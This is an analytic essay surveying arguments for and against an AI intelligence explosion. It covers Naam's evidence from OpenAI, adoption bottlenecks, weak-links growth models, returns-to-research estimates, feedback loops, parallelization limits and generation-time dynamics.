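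Thorstad also disputes a more extreme claim than many authors now make. He asks for evidence that machines will become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, whereas Chan and colleagues worry about progress that is ten times faster, perhaps for only a few years. Thorstad's example of growth that does not continue forever is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975 and which the United Nations expects to level off at about 11 billion. Even so, the world had to feed billions more people.

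### Naam's evidence from inside OpenAI

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) by Ramez Naam, first published on Noahpinion on 27 September, makes the most detailed recent case against an explosion. Naam is a futurist and science fiction writer who predicted the rise of solar power and batteries early. He expects AI to progress very fast compared with nearly any other technology, and to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where machines can check the answers. He also expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

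Naam starts with data OpenAI published in September on tasks its researchers gave to AI. Even on tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that from January to July, the models succeeded on 80% of tasks of about 15 minutes, and that July was no better than the period as a whole. He adds that a similar chart from Anthropic shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research and development tasks, but completing none autonomously.

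Reliability matters because research consists of many steps. Suppose a project has 20 steps and an AI completes each one correctly 80% of the time. If it can't notice and fix its mistakes, it will finish the whole project without an error only about 1% of the time.

Naam contrasts the 15 minutes with results from standard tests. METR estimated that the model Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80% of the time. Naam applies a rule of thumb that this time horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and expects about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. These figures are 16 and 44 times the 15 minutes he finds inside OpenAI. He concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than the tests suggest.

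Part of this gap arises because METR measures the length of a task by the time a generally skilled programmer would need. An expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A tenfold difference would explain most of the 16-fold gap but less of the 44-fold one. An AI also does not have to finish a task alone to be useful. If it does three hours of work and a researcher needs ten minutes to correct it, the research still goes much faster. Naam's evidence is therefore stronger against the claim that AI can already run a laboratory than against the claim that it speeds one up.

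### Diminishing returns

Naam also argues that using much more AI has led to only a little more research. OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per person, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the extra tokens were the only cause of the extra experiments, and the pattern continued, OpenAI would need about a thousand times as many tokens to double the number of experiments.

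The 124-fold figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the starting point was so low. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that it measures the rise since December, and that the typical researcher was still using agents only sparingly at the start of the year. Going from one minute of agent work a day to about two hours is also a 124-fold increase. Experiments need chips as well as code, so a shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments however good the agents are. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) says OpenAI linked the rise in experiments both to its coding tool and to having more computing power. The number of experiments also doesn't measure whether researchers chose better ones. The comparison shows that token use is a bad measure of research progress, but it doesn't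 show how much the agents contributed.

Naam also argues that each further improvement in a model takes more training and thinking time than the last. He points to Anthropic's statement that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current pace of progress. On this view, AI's help mostly offsets the growing difficulty of the work, so research can become much more automated without becoming much faster.

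In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that using more AI agents as researchers helps a laboratory solve many problems faster, but adds much less to its ability to solve harder ones. The clearest evidence he finds suggests that the benefit is logarithmic or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents adds at most the same fixed amount.

To see why this would stop the loop, suppose that ten agents produce one unit of research a week, 100 produce two, and 1,000 produce three. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many agents, which adds about 0.3 units a week. But suppose that each doubling also requires 20% more research than the last. The research needed grows by a fixed percentage while weekly output grows by a fixed amount, so each doubling eventually takes longer than the last and progress slows. Naam contrasts this with the assumption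 in Chan and colleagues' paper that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* takes a more hopeful view of large groups of agents. OpenAI has begun to train models to work together, whereas earlier attempts relied on fixed structures designed by people. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents worked together on the Millennium Prize solution that Patel cites. This shows that a large group can do outstanding work, but not how much worse 1,000 agents would have done. Naam's evidence may also understate how well groups trained to cooperate can perform, since he admits that there are few experiments.

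### How strong the loop would have to be

Naam estimates that the software loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy, that corresponds to a *k* of 0.1 to 0.2. If researchers improved an AI by 10 points, the better AI would add another one or two points, those would lead to 0.1 to 0.4 more, and so on. The total would never exceed 12.5 points. The AI's contribution would make progress up to 25% larger, but the improvements would die out without further human effort or more chips.

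The estimate comes from a model, and Naam calls it a "tentative calibration" that should change with the data. Any estimate of this kind depends on three quantities:

- **How much more research gets done when AI improves.** Naam's evidence is the 15-minute tasks and the small rise in experiments.
- **How much progress the extra research brings.** Here he relies on the diminishing returns to training and thinking time, and on the lack of any clear acceleration so far.
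- **How much harder the next improvement becomes.** The growing resources needed to keep up the same pace are his main evidence.

The loop could become much stronger as automation advances, which is a serious problem for such an estimate. Suppose AI does 90% of research work almost instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their usual speed. Research can then go at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes. If AI takes over the last 10% too, that limit disappears. Data from a laboratory where people still do important parts of the work could therefore make the loop look weaker than it would be after full automation. Naam replies that even fully autonomous researchers would face diminishing returns. That is true, but we can't infer from his figure for today's loop how large those returns would be.

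New evidence from November 2026 suggests that the first quantity is not flat. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The real improvement could be larger if researchers gave the agents harder work as they got better. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says OpenAI has warned that the mix of tasks may have changed. It also reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's version of Epoch AI's index since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's own estimate since late 2024. If the two figures are comparable, progress has sped up by about a sixth.

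Naam answered in November that OpenAI's agents still reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusts for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He puts the figure for Google at nine minutes. Both sides can be right, because an agent can get much better at long tasks while still failing too many short ones to reach 80%. The gains on long tasks probably matter more for the strength of the loop, as long as people correct mistakes. The 80% figure matters more for whether AI could work without that help.

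The assumption that progress has not accelerated is also in doubt. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR thinks AI caused most of this speedup, though critics point out that Anthropic withheld much of the data and that its spending on computing power has grown even faster. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to spending and other inputs.

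If METR is right, Naam probably underestimates the loop. But a pace that doubles once and then stays the same would not be an explosion. Neither METR's finding nor OpenAI's new data shows that AI improvements have stopped getting harder to find.

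## The case that adoption, not invention, sets the pace of change

Naam and his opponents disagree about what happens inside AI companies. Other sceptics think this disagreement matters less than it seems, because inventions change society only when people use them. Even if an intelligence explosion happened quickly inside the laboratories, it could take far longer to transform daily life, according to Axios.

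The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and think people can and should stay in control of it. They think this holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

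### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. The examples below come from slides by Narayanan.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What limits the speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Researchers make models more capable | Large language models | Computing power, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
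| Applications | Companies turn models into products | An AI code editor | Unreliable models, and knowledge that organisations never write down |
| Early adoption | People learn to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn what a tool does well |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and social norms change | Extreme personalisation | Many people having to change together |

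The limit on applications is clearest where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets cars drive in harder conditions, where they collect better data for improving the software. But that process took more than two decades, because safety limited how much companies could expand testing each time.

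Tests can also miss problems that appear in use. The health-software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in the tests it was partly relying on a diagnosis that a doctor had already made.

Adaptation is often slower still. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

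Narayanan and Kapoor say little about recursive self-improvement, which surprised some critics. They explained why in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the problems this causes have become obvious.

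The historical evidence for this view is strongest for factories, hospitals and transport, and weaker for work that people already do entirely on computers. Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that electricity demand will grow slowly, since investors can pay for data centres before customers have learned to use the AI that runs in them.

### The slowest task limits the whole

Economists reach a similar conclusion with a "weak links" model, in which the slowest steps limit the speed of the whole process. Suppose an insurer takes 20 days to settle a claim, ten for paperwork and ten for inspecting the damage. If AI makes the paperwork instantaneous, the claim still takes ten days, and making the AI even better at paperwork won't shorten that. To settle claims ten times as fast as it did originally, the insurer would also have to cut the inspection to two days.

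The economist Charles Jones applies this to research as well as production. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) writes that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that economic growth will not speed up much until machines can do the vast majority of the tasks that are weak links.

Tasks are complements when doing more of one cannot easily make up for doing less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when tasks must come in fixed proportions and below one when they are complements. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical reply to Jones, gives the value he uses as 0.2. If all tasks are equally important, the standard formula is then:

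total output = (average of task output⁻⁴)^(−1/4)

Because of the negative power, a task with enormous output adds almost nothing to the average, so the weakest tasks largely determine the result. Suppose every task starts with an output of one, and AI then makes the output of half of them unlimited. If nothing else changes, total output rises by only 19%. If the people who did those tasks all move to the remaining tasks and double the output there, total output rises to about 2.4 times its original level. Most of the gain therefore depends on reorganising work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

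Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fit a model of this kind to key sectors of the US economy. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Most of the benefit of automation came from moving more tasks to these fast-improving machines. When Jones and Tonetti freeze the set of automated tasks in their model, productivity grows far more slowly, even though the machines keep improving.

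Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't rule out explosive growth. A summary by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) says AI may deliver it, but with a 75-year delay. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, gives the paper's figures as output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary.

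These forecasts rely heavily on the past. According to Bayesian Investor, Jones's model assumes a fixed set of tasks, and about 2% of those that people still do move to machines each year. At that rate, the share left to people halves about every 35 years. At 10% a year, it would halve in less than seven. Bayesian Investor says the model's slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity, but that AI general enough to do the weak links too would remove this constraint. We can't predict how soon such AI will arrive from a century of data on machines built for particular jobs.

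Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *The Three AI Pills* (2026) that most economists treat AI's present weaknesses as permanent. For instance, he says they call AI too expensive for some job when the same level of ability will soon cost far less. This is a fair objection to some forecasts but not to Jones's. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very fast, but argues that being much better or cheaper at some tasks helps little while people still have to do others.

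### Many small jumps

In *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* (Noahpinion, July 2026), the economist Noah Smith observed that an AI had just disproved an 87-year-old mathematical conjecture, yet slightly more people worked in long-distance trucking than a decade earlier. Some people blame bottlenecks for the lack of change, while others suspect that extra intelligence itself has diminishing returns.

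In November 2026, Smith questioned in Noahpinion whether steady progress in AI should produce steady economic growth. He argued that a technology usually spreads once it becomes useful enough to adopt, and that productivity in that use then rises very quickly for a short time. He calls these episodes "little local Singularities" and cites studies of electrification and of machines that use information technology.

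To see how this works, suppose a clerk needs six minutes to process an invoice, and an AI does it at once but makes mistakes that are easy to spot and take an hour each to fix. The AI gradually becomes more reliable:

| Invoices with a mistake | Average time spent fixing mistakes, per invoice | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 5 | 12 minutes | Twice as slow as the clerk |
| 1 in 10 | 6 minutes | No gain |
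| 1 in 20 | 3 minutes | Half the time saved |
| 1 in 100 | 36 seconds | 90% saved |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 seconds | 99% saved |

If the AI's error rate falls from one in five to one in ten, the firm still has no reason to adopt it. Cutting the rate to one in 20 saves half the clerk's time. Once the rate reaches one in 100, further improvement gains the firm little.

This is consistent with the slow history of electrification. One factory can change quickly once electricity is worth the trouble, but the whole country takes decades because factories reach that threshold at different times. The pace for the whole economy therefore depends on how close together in time the thresholds are reached. A single improvement, such as the ability to notice its own mistakes reliably, could make AI useful for many jobs at once. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, that no capability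 threshold will lead to sudden impacts. But crossing many smaller thresholds in the same few years could have much the same effect.

Smith thinks people spend too much time debating whether an intelligence explosion is near, and he also doubts that slowing AI down would prevent one. He points out that even AI's rapid rise in mathematics does not count as an explosion. If AI keeps improving at its present steady pace, he expects it to become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. An accountant whose job AI learns to do may not care whether an explosion was the cause. But the debate still matters, because an explosion could push AI past many thresholds in a year or two instead of a decade or two, leaving people much less time to adjust.

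### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

AI might do some of the work that makes adoption slow. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to adapt AI to their needs. An AI that could do those engineers' job could connect old databases, write training material and test new procedures at thousands of companies at once. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start, instead of converting an old business.

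This seriously challenges the timescale of decades, but it affects some limits on adoption more than others. AI could help write software and instructions almost immediately. It would have more trouble learning what a company's employees know but have never written down, and it can't change a licensing law or make a drug trial safe to rush. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a newsletter footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

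Another reply is that software spreads much faster than factory machinery. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a product is different from changing how you work. They point out that ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million users. They also note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

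Their most striking example partly supports the other side. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which turns reasoning on automatically when needed. This software update removed the need to choose, so adoption didn't have to wait years for people to change their habits. Factory owners could not have installed electric motors that way. Still, getting a better answer in the same chat window is much easier than reorganising a company around AI.

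A reader of *AI as Normal Technology* objected that the revenue of AI companies has grown about as fast as any on record. This is a better objection than one based on user numbers, because customers who keep paying presumably find the product useful, though revenue doesn't show whether they have reorganised their work. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026.

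### Harms that need only one user

Slow adoption offers much less protection against misuse. A hospital may need years to adopt AI safely, but a criminal can use it as soon as it is available. Jones similarly argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI because nearly all of them have to improve, but may bring the dangers sooner because breaking one can be enough. For example, a bad actor with AI that is superhuman at software engineering could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

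Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's dangers may justify restricting what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on resilience, their term for a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

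Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download. They think such limits are hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and the cost keeps falling, even though limits might seem necessary if a superintelligence were about to emerge. They also worry that relying on a few companies creates single points of failure. If someone stole a powerful model, a society that had counted on keeping it secret would have few other defences.

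They therefore prefer measures that would help whether or not an explosion comes, such as better early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that promoting competition and freely available models could make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

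The best precedent for this view is in computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. Defenders used the same tools and had better access to the systems they were testing, so the tools became a normal part of defence. Even so, in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. In biology, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA without restricting AI.

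But defences have to spread too. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and new technology tends to reach these places late. They concede that the US federal government is not known for the coordination that resilience requires. Restricting access to models might help in the short run, but they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones. That may be enough time to fix flaws in a widely used browser, but probably not to replace old software in every hospital.

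## Whether AI research speeds up faster than ideas get harder to find

Slow adoption limits AI's effect on the rest of society, but it does little to stop AI from improving itself inside a laboratory. Whether that loop sustains itself depends on whether better AI speeds up research faster than each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Charles Jones, who also makes the weak-links argument, published a model of these two effects in 1995 to explain technological progress in general, and several recent models of self-improving AI start from it.

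### The standard model

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do, and R for research effort. The model then has one equation:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.68 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts its growth rate to 71% of what it was, as long as research effort stays the same.

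With a fixed number of human researchers, software progress therefore slows whenever β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past progress, including one by Ege Erdil and colleagues and one by Eth and Davidson, agree on this.

Full automation supplies that extra effort. If the stock of chips stays fixed, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 1.68 because there are more researchers and by 0.71 because ideas are harder to find. Together these multiply it by 1.19, so progress speeds up. If β were 1 instead, the combined factor would be 0.84, and progress would slow down.

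Economists usually express this comparison as the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research. r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above one, continues at a constant rate if r is exactly one, and fades if r is below one. Small differences in r matter a great deal, as the following cases show. In each, efficiency first doubles after six months.

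| λ − β | Time for the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) | Total time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 1.3 months | 31 months | 37 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 60 months | 10 years |
| −0.25 | 29 months | 148 months | 82 years |

In the first case, the second ten doublings take less than six months in total, and the equation gives infinite efficiency before the end of month 38. In the last case, progress never stops, but the second ten doublings take about 70 years.

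The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates but not how quickly, so an estimate of r alone is not enough to forecast a date. If r is 1.2 and λ is 1, for example, the first ten doublings take about 38 months. If λ is 0.3 instead, they take about 52 months, which is not much faster than steady growth.

Even if r is below one, and the loop is too weak to sustain itself, progress could still be very fast for a while. Suppose automation replaces thousands of human researchers with millions of equally good machines, a thousandfold increase, and that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, which makes r 0.67. Progress immediately becomes about 32 times as fast. It then slows by 16% each time efficiency doubles, so efficiency doubles 20 times before the pace falls back to where it started. If efficiency was tripling every year under human researchers, it would grow a thousandfold in six months and a millionfold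 in a little over three years. This calculation ignores the chips that experiments need, so the real burst would probably be much smaller.

The model also leaves out gains in intelligence. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that A measures how efficiently AI runs, not how intelligent it is. The equation describes what he calls a "labour explosion", in which the number of equally able researchers keeps growing. He treats this as something like a lower bound, because a laboratory could also use its research effort to make each researcher more intelligent, and would presumably choose the best mixture. Nobody has a good equation for gains in intelligence, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

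### What past progress suggests about r

Researchers can't observe λ and β directly, but they can estimate r without them. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, research effort must have grown just fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. In that case, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Moore's law is a simple example. To make up for the 18-fold fall in research productivity, the chip industry needed about 18 times as much research, or about 4.2 doublings. Capacity doubled about 21.5 times over the same 43 years. Dividing 21.5 by 4.2 gives an r of about five, so each doubling of research still produced about five doublings of capacity.

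The figure for AI software is much closer to one. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year, so efficiency has tripled annually. They also estimate that the leading companies' research staff and their chips for experiments have each grown about threefold a year. Because efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate, r is about one, which is the border between acceleration and decline.

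That precision is an accident of rounding. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of efficiency growth, and each gives a different r if research effort triples every year:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining (the first and most general stage of training), for small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, for the largest models | 0.8 |
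| 3-fold | Pretraining, the figure they use | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All the methods that go into a model | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All the methods, by a more recent estimate | 2.1 |

The estimates of research effort are no more certain. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, but they include people who do no research. If total research effort has only doubled each year while efficiency has tripled, r is about 1.6. The 2.6 that Naam takes from Chan and colleagues' paper also falls within this range. If it means that doubling research input eventually multiplies efficiency by 2.6, r is about 1.4.

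AI has also recently become a large research input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this input out of their calculation because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. If it makes up 10% of research spending and grows 100-fold in a year while everything else triples, research effort grows more than fourfold, and r falls to about 0.76 unless efficiency has also started to grow faster. But the shortcut works only when growth is steady, so it becomes less reliable as AI begins to change the pace of research.

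Together, these figures put r between about 0.4 and 2, a range that includes values that would produce a clear fizzle and values that would produce a powerful explosion. They are compatible with Forethought's estimate of about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. They don't justify confidence in either direction.

### How strong the loop is today

The condition that r must exceed one assumes that AI does all the research. Today people still do much of it, so better software does not translate directly into more research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much AI's capability improves when efficiency rises, and by how much more research gets done when capability improves. The loop sustains itself if the product is above one.

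They measure capability with Epoch AI's index. Past models suggest that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. If r is one, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double the amount of research, which would offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement. That is roughly 15% more research for every point.

The best available comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop roughly 60% of the strength it would need.

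This is much stronger than the 10% to 20% implied by Naam's estimate, but 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think it very likely that the staff overestimated their gains. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would imply about 4% per point. Labour is also only one part of research, so making people four times as productive does not quadruple the amount of research.

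However, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends heavily on r. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, r is about 2.1, and the threshold drops from 15% per point to about 7%. A gain of 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but a gain of 4% would not. If r is 0.4, the threshold rises to about 40%, and today's loop falls far short of it.

The average gain per point can also understate recent gains. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points made researchers 1.2 times as productive and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the last eight would then have added about 16%, roughly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun but could begin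 soon.

Their calculation matches the standard model once AI does all the research and doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers, because the two extra quantities then multiply to one and only r is left. A weak loop today could therefore still lead to an explosion after full automation, but only if r is above one.

Cunningham and colleagues depart from the standard model mainly in doubting that the exponents stay constant, which is why they expect growth spurts. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's computation by a factor of 1,000, the total falls from 100 units to just over 50. Progress looks very fast for a while, then almost stops until someone improves the other process. A measurement taken during the spurt might well show an r above one.

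### Two feedback loops in one economy

AI research can improve more than software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the standard model to an economy where several kinds of research can help one another. AI creates two kinds of feedback in this economy.

Technological feedback occurs when progress in one field of research speeds up another, as when better software provides more researchers to design chips. Economic feedback occurs when extra output pays for more chips, which do more work of every kind, including research. Growth becomes explosive when the two together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

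Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate growth alone can do so together. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises software's monthly gains by 0.6% and chips' monthly gains by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips raises chips' gains by 0.6% and software's by 0.5%. If only software improves, its monthly gains rise more slowly than its level, so its growth rate falls. But if both improve by 1%, the monthly gains in each rise by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. For any number of fields, growth can accelerate in this way if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these effects, a measure of their combined strength, exceeds one.

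In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues apply the test using labour's share of national income, the returns to research in each field, and the share of tasks that AI does. If AI takes over an equal share of tasks in every part of the economy, the threshold for explosive growth is only 13%. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate, so growth would not look explosive even most of the way to the threshold. Tasks in chip research count several times as much toward the threshold as tasks in ordinary production, because past returns to chip research have been so high.

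The low threshold depends on an assumption about how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues assume that more output from one task can fairly easily make up for less from another. If AI makes 13% of tasks a thousand times more productive, total output rises to about 2.5 times its original level under their assumption. Under the value Jones uses for weak links, which makes substitution between tasks harder, it rises by less than 4% because the other 87% of tasks limit total output. Changing this assumption alone is enough to turn an explosive economy into a fairly ordinary one.

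Machines have taken over much more than 13% of the work that people did two centuries ago without causing explosive growth, which is a good reason not to read the 13% as a forecast. AI could be different, because the automated workers improve as fast as software and chips do. Davidson and colleagues describe bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI, but they find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough to keep the remaining human tasks from holding it back.

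In their simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, the model reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in the rest of the economy. The simulation leaves out the bottlenecks, and the authors call it an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation. It also starts from full automation of software research, so the six years do not include the time needed to achieve that. An economy only just above the threshold could grow for many decades before the equations reached infinity.

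The result is most useful for comparing the loops. Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework for their economic loops, but base their calculation on software alone, partly because they expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower. Five per cent automation elsewhere lets money and better chips reinforce the software loop. An r slightly below one for software would therefore not rule out accelerating AI progress, but the acceleration would have to wait for factories and investment.

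### A million researchers on one problem

The standard model allows for researchers getting in each other's way, but it assumes that doubling their number always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether from 10 to 20 or from one million to two million. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't hold for very large numbers of researchers.

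He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. However many join the team, they will not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify an improvement, build it and test it, and the next improvement may depend on the result. There is a limit to how much research effort a project can use at any moment.

Researchers cannot run every possible experiment at once, because there are too many. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, could only be zero or one, there would be two to the power of ten trillion possible models. Researchers have to use the results of earlier experiments to decide which ones to try next. More chips let them run more experiments at the same time, but do not shorten a series of steps that each depend on the one before.

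A large research group also needs members with different ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of the same model currently have very similar biases, though he thinks developers could eventually make them more varied than a human team. Copies are already easier to coordinate than human researchers, since a new copy can start with all the information the existing copies have.

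Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, "parallelization technology", which covers anything that helps more researchers work usefully at once. Software for coordinating teams of agents is one example, and an accurate simulator for testing factory changes is another. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly this limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of effective researchers, the standard result holds.
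- If it rises more slowly, but still fast enough, there is an explosion that takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In terms of the standard model, an r of 1.2 means the limit has to rise by at least 0.83% for each 1% gain in efficiency. With an r of 2, 0.5% would be enough. High returns to research therefore leave more room for poor coordination, but an r above one is no longer sufficient for an explosion. An r below one still rules out an explosion in software alone.

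Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Naam's claim that extra agents add less and less could be correct for today's agents without holding for better-organised ones. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and the same amount of time. Researchers could then see at what size extra agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Keeping the time fixed matters because ideas also get harder to find as a project goes on, which is easy to confuse with the shrinking benefit of adding agents.

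### Why infinity needs ever shorter cycles

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, so that each small gain in software immediately produces more research. In practice, a laboratory has to finish designing and training a model before the model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether a finite-time singularity is possible.

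Suppose each new generation takes six months, however good the AI gets, and squares the efficiency of the last. If efficiency starts at 2, it reaches 4 after six months, then 16, then 256, then 65,536 after two years, and about 18 billion billion after three. This growth eventually outpaces any exponential, and the time needed for each doubling shrinks towards zero. But efficiency is still finite at any date, because only a finite number of generations have passed and each added a finite amount.

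This is faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. In the standard equation, any r above one makes efficiency infinite at a definite date, so faster-than-exponential growth always leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. When improvements arrive in separate steps, the normal outcome is growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite.

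To reach infinity, the loop must repeat infinitely many times in a finite period, so the time each generation takes must shrink towards zero. If that time halves with each generation, like the doubling times in Yudkowsky's 1996 example, each generation could add only one point to an unlimited scale and the total would still become infinite at a definite date. A slower decline, such as 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, is not enough.

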